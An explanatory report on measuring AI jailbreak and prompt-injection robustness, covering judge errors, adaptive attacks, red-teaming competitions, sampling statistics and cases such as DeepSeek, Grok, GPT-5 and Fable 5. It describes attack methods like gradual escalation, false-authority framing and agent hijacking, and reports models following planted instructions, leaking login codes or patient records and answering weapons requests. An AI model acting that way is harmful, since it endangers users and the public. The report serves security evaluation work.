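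A judge's false alarms inflate the measured success of some attacks more than others. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request, so the judge has up to 10,000 chances to flag a harmless reply. In one comparison, it looked like the strongest attack but became the weakest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged replies to each request instead of stopping at the first.

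The "coin flip" result applies to hard cases, however. People labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. Because no one labelled the unflagged replies, *A Coin Flip for Safety* can show that judges overcount successful attacks but not how many the flagging judge missed.

False alarms matter most when the true failure rate is very low. Pal calculates that if the judge wrongly flagged more than about 1.8% of harmless replies, the best models' failures on plain requests could all be false alarms. Pal also found that the judge agreed less with a human checker on the models that failed most often. Only one person checked the judge's work, on a tenth of the replies.

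Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that some studies count any reply without a refusal phrase, others count replies that break a company's policy, and others score how harmful the reply is. Their own judge removes irrelevant material from a reply, then checks whether the rest fully answers the harmful question. It agreed with human labels on 97.27% of 330 difficult replies. This suggests that judges can do much better than chance when the definition is clear, although Huang and colleagues created both the judge and the definition behind the labels. The definition is also strict, so a reply containing half of a dangerous procedure may count as a failed attack.

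### Automated search

A program can also invent attacks as it goes along. It proposes candidates, scores how close each one came to working, and uses the best to propose more. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, sorts attacks into seven families. In some, the program follows numerical signals from the model, and in others a second language model writes the attacks and improves them after each refusal. Tests like these again usually produce a success rate. Xu and colleagues object that this figure doesn't show whether an attack works reliably or carries over to other models.

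This kind of search is adaptive, which can greatly increase an attack's success rate. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, including extra instructions to the model, training on known attacks, filters, and hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, generally against fixed lists of attacks or automated searches that weren't designed with the defence in mind. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and got success rates above 90% against most of them. Against one model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% on the fixed test to 96%. The most resistant filter failed 71% of the time.

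Because the attack program uses the judge's scores to guide its search, it may find attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to rule this out, so their result is much stronger evidence than a success rate from an automated judge alone.

The experiments have limits. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much that would cost. They also attacked most defences one at a time, while a commercial product may have several layers. They report that combining filters didn't stop their attacks, but they still consider filters useful against unskilled attackers. The experiments are strong evidence that a defence with a near-zero score on a fixed test can offer almost no protection against a determined attacker, but they don't show what a typical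 criminal would achieve.

Search methods are hard to compare because many of them get a large number of tries. An attack called Generation Exploitation had a reported success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for an older method. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method could pick the most promising of 392 replies to each request, while the older one got a single reply. In their own experiment, they sent undisguised harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its replies more random. At least one reply counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model, with a different judge. Some of the success credited to clever attacks may therefore come from repeated tries.

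Automated search also misses attacks that people find. On the same subset of defences and scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a human red-teaming contest collectively succeeded every time. The comparison was uneven because more than 500 people took part in the contest, but the result is a good reason to include the public in testing.

### Public competitions

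In a public competition, anyone can attack a set of models for prize money. Working with UK AISI and several leading developers, Gray Swan ran one on prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

Each scenario gave an agent a harmless job, such as sorting email or fixing code, and let the participant write one piece of text that the agent would read while doing it. To win, the participant had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final message to the user. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a second automated judge scored the message.

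Participants broke every model, with 8,648 successful attempts in total. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are shares of all attempts, including beginners' failures and first drafts, so 0.5% doesn't mean that only one attacker in 200 could break Opus 4.5. Participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

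For every model, the number of successful attacks grew at a roughly steady rate as participants made more attempts, partly because they reused attacks that worked. One participant wrote a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A competition's results can therefore depend on whether one unusually good attacker enters.

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also notes that attacks carry over from stronger models to weaker ones but seldom the other way.

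Because of this pattern, replay tests are only as strong as the models their attacks came from. MLCommons tuned its jailbreaks on Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and a small Qwen model, all older than most of the models it then tested. This may partly explain why several large models had small or negative gaps, though MLCommons hasn't tested that explanation.

Unlike most real attackers, participants in the competition could read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they had only one message in which to cause it, so they couldn't build up an attack over several turns. Most models ran with extended reasoning switched off. Several of the companies whose models took part helped to sponsor the contest and write up the results, although participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

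An earlier Gray Swan contest allowed longer conversations. In an example from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a participant talked an assistant into opening and disclosing another patient's medical records.

The models in the 2025 competition are now old, but the organisers planned from the start to repeat it with new scenarios. They had held several more rounds by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week bug bounty against agents as customers use them.

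### Experts with inside access

In the deepest tests, specialists attack one model after being told how its safeguards work. They might also get white-box access to the model. Even seeing a filter's suspicion score for each attempt helps them a great deal, because they can see whether their last change made the attack better or worse.

Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that attacks succeed more often when the attacker knows how a defence works. One of the twelve defences they tested relied on a hidden check. Their search beat it 76% of the time without information about the check and 95% of the time with information about how it worked. They recommend that companies give human red-teamers the details of every defence, following the old security rule that a system should hold up even when the enemy knows its design.

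CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* shows what a specialist team can add by comparing results before and after its work. CAISI tested an agent running on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces where an agent faces prompt injections while doing a job for its user. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

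The new Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest known attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and red-teamers from UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model, and the best of these worked 81% of the time. The team wrote the attacks using one group of user tasks and measured them on another, so they hadn't just fitted the attacks to the test questions. The attacks also worked in three other simulated settings they weren't designed for. A test that used only the known attacks would therefore have missed most of the danger, although the model is two years old and these percentages don't measure how well current models resist attack.

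CAISI also warns against relying on averages. Across five of the attacker's tasks, the average success rate was 57%, but the tasks ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. If an agent nearly always fell for the first task and usually refused the second, the average would be far from the attacker's success rate on either.

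Instead of a percentage, experts sometimes report the hours they needed, as UK AISI's red-teamers do, or a price, as FAR.AI does. They may also only describe the flaws they found, which is enough to get them fixed. Chouldechova and colleagues don't object to red-teaming of that kind, since it doesn't involve claims about rates. But these results are hard to compare between models, because a second team with other skills might have needed half the time. A small team is also limited to the attacks its members think of.

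### Repeated attempts and untried attacks

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work on the next try. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of working, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that works 2% of the time therefore has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of working at least once in 50 tries, but a tester who tried it only once would most likely record a pass.

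Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, found more failures when they collected up to five replies to each request than with a single reply. Most of the extra failures appeared by about the third reply. However, they used small models and simple automated judges. Three tries would be far too few for a leading model that fails once in several hundred.

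Suppose instead that a tester makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. Its 95% upper bound is the rate *p* at which 300 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 1%. A shortcut is to divide three by the number of attempts. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

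A test that puts a bound of 1% on the success rate can't rule out a weakness that an equally persistent attacker would almost certainly find. If the true rate were 1%, an attacker who also made 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If the judge misses some successes, the bound has to be higher.

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is often untrue in practice. When CAISI repeated its attacks on the five tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. With an independent 57% chance on every attempt, at least one success in 25 would have been practically certain. The average stopped at 80% because the chances differed greatly from case to case, and repetition does little for an attack that hardly ever works on a particular task. In other situations, the formula underestimates the risk,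 because a human attacker learns from each refusal and the fiftieth attempt may be much better than the first. A company that suspends suspicious accounts can lower the attacker's chances by cutting the attempts short.

Neither figure covers attacks that nobody tried. The 64% applies to one particular attack, and the 1% bound applies to the attack tested, or at most to the collection from which the tester randomly drew the 300 attempts. More attempts make the estimate more precise but don't extend it to untested methods. CAISI could have run the strongest known attack on Sonnet thousands of times and become very sure of the 11% success rate, but the test would still have missed the attack that worked 81% of the time, because nobody had written it yet.

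## New models that failed against known attacks

Developers can run known attacks against a model before release, but several prominent models have still launched with weaknesses that such tests would have exposed.

### DeepSeek R1 and its successors

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers, on January 20, 2025. Eleven days later, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a security test of it. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench's 400 and used a program to search for a jailbreak for each one. The program succeeded on all 50, for less than $50 in total.

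Fifty requests is a large enough sample that breaking all of them was unlikely to be luck. If the program could break only 94% of HarmBench's requests, it would have had about a 5% chance of breaking 50 in a row.

Some other models did much better. Dyos (2025) reported in *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts* that attacks on OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded for 26% of the requests. But the rate for Meta's Llama 3.1 was 96%, according to Futurism. Cisco suspected that DeepSeek's cheap training methods had damaged R1's safeguards. Llama's score makes that less convincing, since Meta had spent far more on its model and attacks on it succeeded nearly as often. Cisco also sells a product that runs tests like this one, and mentioned it in the write-up.

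DeepSeek did not need exactly the same test to find these weaknesses, and could not have run it, because the search program went beyond the version that the researchers had published. The HarmBench requests had been public for almost a year. TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking* reports that, according to Alex Polyakov of the security firm Adversa AI, many of the jailbreaks that worked on R1 had been public for years. SecurityWeek likewise reported that R1 was vulnerable to old methods that other developers had already dealt with.

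DeepSeek released an updated version of the model, R1-0528, in May 2025. On September 30, CAISI published an evaluation of R1, R1-0528 and a third DeepSeek model, V3.1, alongside four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but it still complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents running on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow an attacker's planted instructions. In one hijacking test, a DeepSeek agent tried to send out the user's two-factor login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for the American models, Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals,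 Warn Researchers*.

NIST gives no date for the jailbreaking technique. But DeepSeek had known about Cisco's result for about four months when it released R1-0528, so it had good reason to test the model for jailbreaks.

CAISI had a national interest in the outcome. President Trump's AI Action Plan had told it to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented this evaluation as evidence that "American AI dominates". Other testers have found similar weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, so there is little reason to doubt the 94%. The comparison is more open to question, because CAISI used models from two of the more safety-minded American developers. A reference group that included Llama 3.1 might have looked much worse.

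The conditions weren't quite equal either. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, without any filters DeepSeek uses on its website, while outsiders normally reach GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 only through their developers' servers. The result applies to the people who download DeepSeek's models and run them this way, but it probably overstates the gap between the companies' finished products.

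The clearest case is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was out by April 2026. FAR.AI published a test of it, *Security Stress Test*, on May 11. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) first sent the model plain requests for help with weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and it refused every one. They then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The jailbreak worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes of an attacker's time.

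Two other attacks, one based on false authority and the other on planting words at the start of the model's reply, succeeded 99.6% of the time. They took about 45 and 150 minutes, respectively. Struppek and colleagues ran all the attacks through DeepSeek's paid service, so any filters the company used there didn't stop them. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

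### Why direct requests mislead

A tester who sent V4-Pro only direct requests would have given it a perfect score. Refusal training works largely by example, so a model can learn to refuse the requests it saw in training without learning to refuse the same content inside a story, in code, or alongside a claim that the user has special permission.

Investigators at the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, saw the same pattern in 2026 when ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all refused to help them at first and then helped anyway, according to Brinsa (2026) in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*. The investigators obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive, Gliha and Freeman (2026) reported in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. They ran only four covert tests, which show that the safeguards can fail but not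 how often.

Adding old jailbreaks to the test helps only if the tester picks the right ones. V4-Pro was one of the models that behaved better under attack in MLCommons' benchmark, but a tester who started with the attacks that had worked on V3.2 would have found the vulnerability in 15 minutes. A developer releasing a new version of a model should probably first try the attacks that worked on its predecessor.

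Public comparisons have begun to test models against known attacks. The safety index that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026 includes a test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques, according to the firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026).

### One message or a whole conversation

A test that includes jailbreaks can still miss a great deal if each attack is only one message. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues at Cisco, November 2025) compared one-message attacks with longer conversations on eight open-weight models dating from July 2024 to August 2025.

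For the one-message test, they sent each model 1,024 prompts from Cisco's private collection. For the conversations, they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo play the attacker. It started each conversation with one of 96 harmful aims and one of five strategies, such as escalating gradually or breaking a request into harmless-looking pieces, and adjusted each message to the tested model's last reply. A conversation usually lasted five to ten turns.

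Single-message attacks succeeded 13% of the time on average, and attacks spread over a conversation succeeded 64% of the time. Mistral Large 2 had the highest rates in both tests, at 22% and 93%. Some other models ranked very differently in the two tests. Microsoft's Phi-4 tied for the lowest rate on single messages, at 6%, but 54% of the conversations succeeded against it. Google's Gemma 3 1B had the lowest rate in conversations, at 26%, although four other models had lower rates than its 15% on single messages.

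Chang and colleagues credit Google's attention to safety for Gemma's result. They may be right, but Gemma was also by far the smallest model in the study. A model that small may fail to keep track of a long conversation or be unable to produce what the attacker wants, and a judge could easily mistake either failure for good behaviour.

Microsoft researchers had described the gradual-escalation strategy in April 2024, before any of the eight models came out, so each developer could have tested for it. The percentages are less reliable than the general finding, because GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old and fairly weak model, both wrote the attacks and judged the replies. The number of conversations is also unclear. Trying every strategy with every aim would take 480 conversations per model, but Chang and colleagues give a total of 499 for all eight. That would leave about 62 per model, enough to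 show a jump from 13% to 64% but not to separate models with similar scores. Cisco used its own commercial testing product and says the findings are meant to show the value of such products.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is the most instructive of the eight models. OpenAI had published its own jailbreak results for the model, with refusal rates between 96% and 98%. Cisco found a similar result with one-message attacks, which succeeded 6% of the time, but attacks over a conversation succeeded 40% of the time. OpenAI appears to have reported its results accurately, but they gave readers little idea how the model behaved after several turns.

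Open-weight models can resist known attacks. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI published its results about three weeks later in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks and picked the best one for each situation, but never hijacked the model. CAISI also sent 30 malicious cyber requests using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of them, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

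GLM-5.2 did worse on ten tasks that asked it to act as an agent and develop working exploits, without any openly malicious wording. It refused none of them. Still, a favourable result from CAISI is fairly persuasive, because CAISI had a strong incentive to publicise a Chinese model's failures.

### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 covers closed models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe how they broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, such as fictional framings, claims of authority and ways of encoding text. Most came from papers, code repositories and online forums, and FAR.AI devised a few. The team rewrote the blocks instead of copying them, because companies often block the exact wording of a popular jailbreak without fixing the weakness it exploits.

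A program then combined the blocks at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer built another 500. The team tested them on 360 harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, it first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it if it worked on fewer than half. It tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, and then on all 72 in the domain. An attack that worked on at least 75% of those counted as a universal jailbreak.

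| Model | Direct requests answered (of 360) | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well on direct requests, even though the team asked each question ten times and counted a single slip as a failure. Their results under known jailbreaks were completely different. More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal.

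Grok's developer, xAI, is now part of SpaceX and also goes by SpaceXAI. It launched Grok 4.5 on July 9, according to Park (2026) in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, and FAR.AI tested the model in the week of July 13. The attacks combined techniques in new ways, but nearly all of the techniques were already public. Two weeks earlier, FAR.AI had tested the previous model, Grok 4.3, and found ten universal jailbreaks in biology with the expert's attacks. Grok 4.5 had none in biology, but it had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

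Filters explain part of the pattern. FAR.AI recorded how often each company's system blocked a direct request before the model wrote anything. Google's system blocked at least 97% of the biological requests and almost nothing in the other domains. SpaceXAI's blocked more than 80% of the biological requests, under 40% of the chemical ones and few of the rest. Both companies' models had universal jailbreaks in every domain except biology. Anthropic's system blocked every request in every domain. But OpenAI's let most chemical and explosives requests through to the model, which still withstood the attacks, so filtering can't be the only defence that works.

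The $58 figure is roughly what FAR.AI spent on the random search against Grok 4.5, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI writes that the figure fell to $24 for cyber alone, and that the $58 attack worked in every domain it tested. The second claim conflicts with the technical report, where a jailbreak needs to work in only one domain to count and none worked in biology.

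Timm and colleagues also calculated a price for an attacker who wants just one jailbreak and stops on finding it:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts spent on each attack

This version adjusts for near-duplicates, because ten variations on one trick are harder to find by chance than ten different tricks. It puts Grok 4.5 at $102 for chemical weapons and $206 for cyber. Cyber is therefore Grok's cheapest domain by one method and the most expensive of its four breakable domains by the other, perhaps because many of the cyber jailbreaks were similar. No single dollar figure should be relied on, but the order of the models is much more reliable and stayed the same in every setting the team tried.

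The lower bound of $14,000 for the two strongest models comes from the rule that converts failed attempts into an upper limit on the success rate. If a universal jailbreak exists among attacks of this kind, FAR.AI is 95% confident that finding it would cost at least that much. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same bound for biology, where the search also found no universal jailbreak. The figure therefore reflects how long FAR.AI searched more than how strong Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are. The actual cost could be $15,000 or $1.5 million.

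FAR.AI acknowledges that it left out adaptive attacks, which cost more to run but work best against well-defended models, and that it didn't test agents. It checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct, so some "successful" attacks may have produced useless instructions. The prices are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools. On the other hand, team members labelled 600 replies and found that the automated judge had missed 24% of the real successes and wrongly flagged only 2% of the failures, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low.

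Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that the results don't comprehensively assess Gemini's safety, since jailbreaks differ in severity. That is fair, but a method that works on three-quarters of requests about explosives is hard to dismiss as minor.

### Old jailbreaks on new Claude models

Known attacks can also show whether a developer is improving. 0DIN runs its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks against each new model at launch. It found 130 that worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, as Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*.

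The count of 11 is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after its release on June 9, 2026, before 0DIN had finished testing it. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or the number of jailbreaks 0DIN had tried by then, so the unfinished testing could explain part of the fall from 91 to 11. It doesn't affect the earlier fall from 130 to 91. If the catalogue grew between those two tests, as one would expect, the real improvement was larger than the counts suggest. Hall's article promotes a scanner that 0DIN sells to run these tests, but reporting a steep fall in working jailbreaks doesn't obviously help 0DIN sell it.

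0DIN found 91 jailbreaks for Opus 4.8, but FAR.AI tested the same model a few weeks later and found no universal ones. They were probably counting different things. FAR.AI required an attack to work on most requests in one of the most heavily guarded domains, while a catalogue like 0DIN's can include attacks that work on only a few, less dangerous requests.

In a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI attributed such progress to effort and investment. He said he had seen little sign of models becoming harder to jailbreak just by becoming smarter. This fits the leaderboard, where four models of broadly similar ability ended up far apart. Davies added that his team had still jailbroken every model it had tested.

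The newest models still fail against known attacks, though less often. Gray Swan tests new releases with attacks from its public competitions. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of success on Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, and a 1.4% chance on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Untested, or released anyway?

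A developer whose model fails against a known attack may never have run the test, or may have run it and released the model anyway. The documents don't show which happened at DeepSeek, and the company did not immediately respond when Dyos asked about R1. Chang and colleagues found that the technical reports from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not mention safety or security, but this is weak evidence that the companies skipped testing. Z.ai published no security results for GLM-5.2 either, yet CAISI found that model fairly resistant, so Z.ai either tested it without saying so or got lucky.

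Some developers leave defences to others as a matter of policy. Mistral stated that its Large 2 model "does not have any moderation mechanisms", and Meta told developers that they were "in the driver seat" in tailoring safety. More testing before release would have changed little in these cases, because the companies expected deployers to add the missing safeguards.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, though it said it had tested the model internally, according to Nolan (2025) in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. By April 2026 it was publishing test results. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) lists a violation rate of 2% or less under jailbreaks, but a 33% success rate for prompt injections on AgentDojo and 30% compliance with harmful tasks when the model worked as an agent. xAI found and published a serious weakness but kept the model on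 the market.

Grok 4.5 is harder to classify because SpaceXAI doesn't say whether it had its jailbreak test results before launch. *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), which came out five days after the model, includes a section on jailbreaks, and the company says that it ran its evaluations on the final version of the model unless it states otherwise. If its jailbreak tests resembled the ones for Grok 4.20, they may have found almost no failures, and the company may have believed that the model was safe a few days before FAR.AI found 63 universal jailbreaks by shuffling old tricks at random.

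## Attacks found after extensive testing

DeepSeek and SpaceXAI could have found many of their models' weaknesses by trying attacks that were already known. OpenAI and Anthropic did much more testing and had people attack their models for thousands of hours, but outsiders still announced jailbreaks of GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 within days of launch. How much each jailbreak counts against the testing depends largely on what it let an attacker do.

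### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

People use "jailbreak" both for a trick that gets one forbidden answer and for a method that gets past a whole set of safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. No classifier can perfectly separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, so Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request inside this margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do one particular dangerous thing, and a universal jailbreak gets it to do an entire class of dangerous tasks.

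Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because serious attacks take many steps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that the useful part of a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each exchange soon spends a lot of money and gets worse work from the model. An attacker with a universal jailbreak can find it once and reuse it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe.

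This reasoning doesn't apply to every harm. A single answer can reveal someone's medical history or encourage suicide in a person who is considering it, so even a narrow jailbreak can be serious.

### GPT-5 and the petrol bombs

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. It trained the model with a new method, "safe-completion", which is meant to make answers safer and more helpful than refusal training does. A company spokesperson said that people inside and outside OpenAI spent about 5,000 hours red-teaming the model, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*.

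At least three groups said they had jailbroken GPT-5 within a day. Two security firms got it to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail by approaching the subject gradually, NeuralTrust in three messages and Tenable in four. A third firm, SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios. It gave the model a security score of 2.4% without standing safety instructions and 43.4% with basic ones, so the score depends as much on the setup as on the model.

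OpenAI's threat model for GPT-5, which it largely reused for GPT-5.6, centres on people who want to cause severe biological or chemical harm, such as a novice trying to produce a known pathogen. OpenAI expects such a person to need repeated help as problems arise. It worries less about one bad answer getting past one layer of defence, because frequent refusals and account bans would still hinder that person.

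Instructions for a petrol bomb are much easier to get from a model than guidance on making a biological weapon, because they fit into one answer and people have made petrol bombs for generations without a chatbot. The firms therefore showed that GPT-5 would break its rules, but not that it would provide such guidance.

That only partly defends the testing. Microsoft researchers had described gradual escalation more than a year earlier, and Tenable's technique was similar to theirs. OpenAI's testers could have tried it with a request for petrol bomb instructions in a few minutes. Perhaps they did and OpenAI judged the result tolerable, or perhaps nearly all the hours went into more serious subjects. We can't tell from the 5,000-hour total, which doesn't show what the testers were looking for. Either way, GPT-5's failure looks more like another case of a known attack succeeding than of attackers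 outthinking the testers.

### Fable 5 before its launch

Claude Fable 5 is a better test of what long red-teaming can do because Anthropic's testers were looking for the most serious kind of jailbreak. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on its cyber safeguards. The US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own teams then attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

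None of them found a universal jailbreak, and neither did a bug bounty that ran for more than 1,000 hours. One outside partner sent the model harmful cyber requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the requests. The one warning, which Anthropic disclosed in its launch post, was that UK AISI had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

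Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It expected people to find narrow jailbreaks, and thought that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. It aimed to make finding one slow and expensive enough that it could notice and stop an attacker first. To help with this, it began keeping all traffic to the model for 30 days, including traffic from business customers.

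Even a long search can miss a universal jailbreak. The shortcut of dividing three by the number of failed attempts also works for hours of searching, if every hour is equally likely to turn up a universal jailbreak. A thousand hours without a success are compatible with an average of one every 333 hours. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. If a thousand of them each spent an hour one evening trying to break it, they would match the total time spent in the bounty.

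Hours of attack effort are not all equal, and treating them as equal can overstate or understate the risk. Most members of the public are less skilled than bounty hunters, and Anthropic can suspend their accounts. But if a jailbreak takes one expert a month of continuous work, a hundred people who try for ten hours each may never find it.

### The launch and the directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Soon afterwards, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 by using several AI agents to write the prompts. Pliny posted screenshots of its answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives.

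Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this wasn't a real jailbreak (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). In its view, Pliny had talked the model out of its refusals, which is possible with almost any language model, but hadn't beaten the separate classifiers that guard against the worst harms. It said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only public information. The claim about the source of the answers is plausible, since the older Opus 4.8 takes over when a classifier flags a request. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) writes that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days", though he doesn't discuss how much the bypass unlocked.

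Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had meanwhile found their own way around the safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut off both models for everyone. This was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

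Accounts differ on which jailbreak caused the directive. Hall, writing for Mozilla's bug-bounty programme 0DIN, calls Pliny's viral post the "proximate cause". Anthropic says the cause was the Amazon report. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, in effect agrees with Anthropic. He spoke of a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, and Lawfare says this partner was reportedly Amazon. According to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, officials also told Politico that Amazon's findings were the "proof" they needed.

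Anthropic says the directive letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had not released it by June 17, according to ClearanceJobs (2026). But Anthropic and the administration disagreed about nearly everything else, so their agreement on Amazon is good evidence. Pliny's post may still have made officials more willing to believe that the safeguards were weak.

### How serious was Amazon's finding?

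Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed controls only when the company refused. A senior official said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Anthropic hadn't taken the request seriously enough. Another told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging. These statements are mostly about Anthropic's behavior. Only Sacks's phrase describes what the jailbreak could do, and it comes without technical evidence.

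Anthropic disputes both parts. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had received no earlier warning of a threat to national security. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. Anthropic said on June 12 that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and that the flaws the model found were minor and already known.

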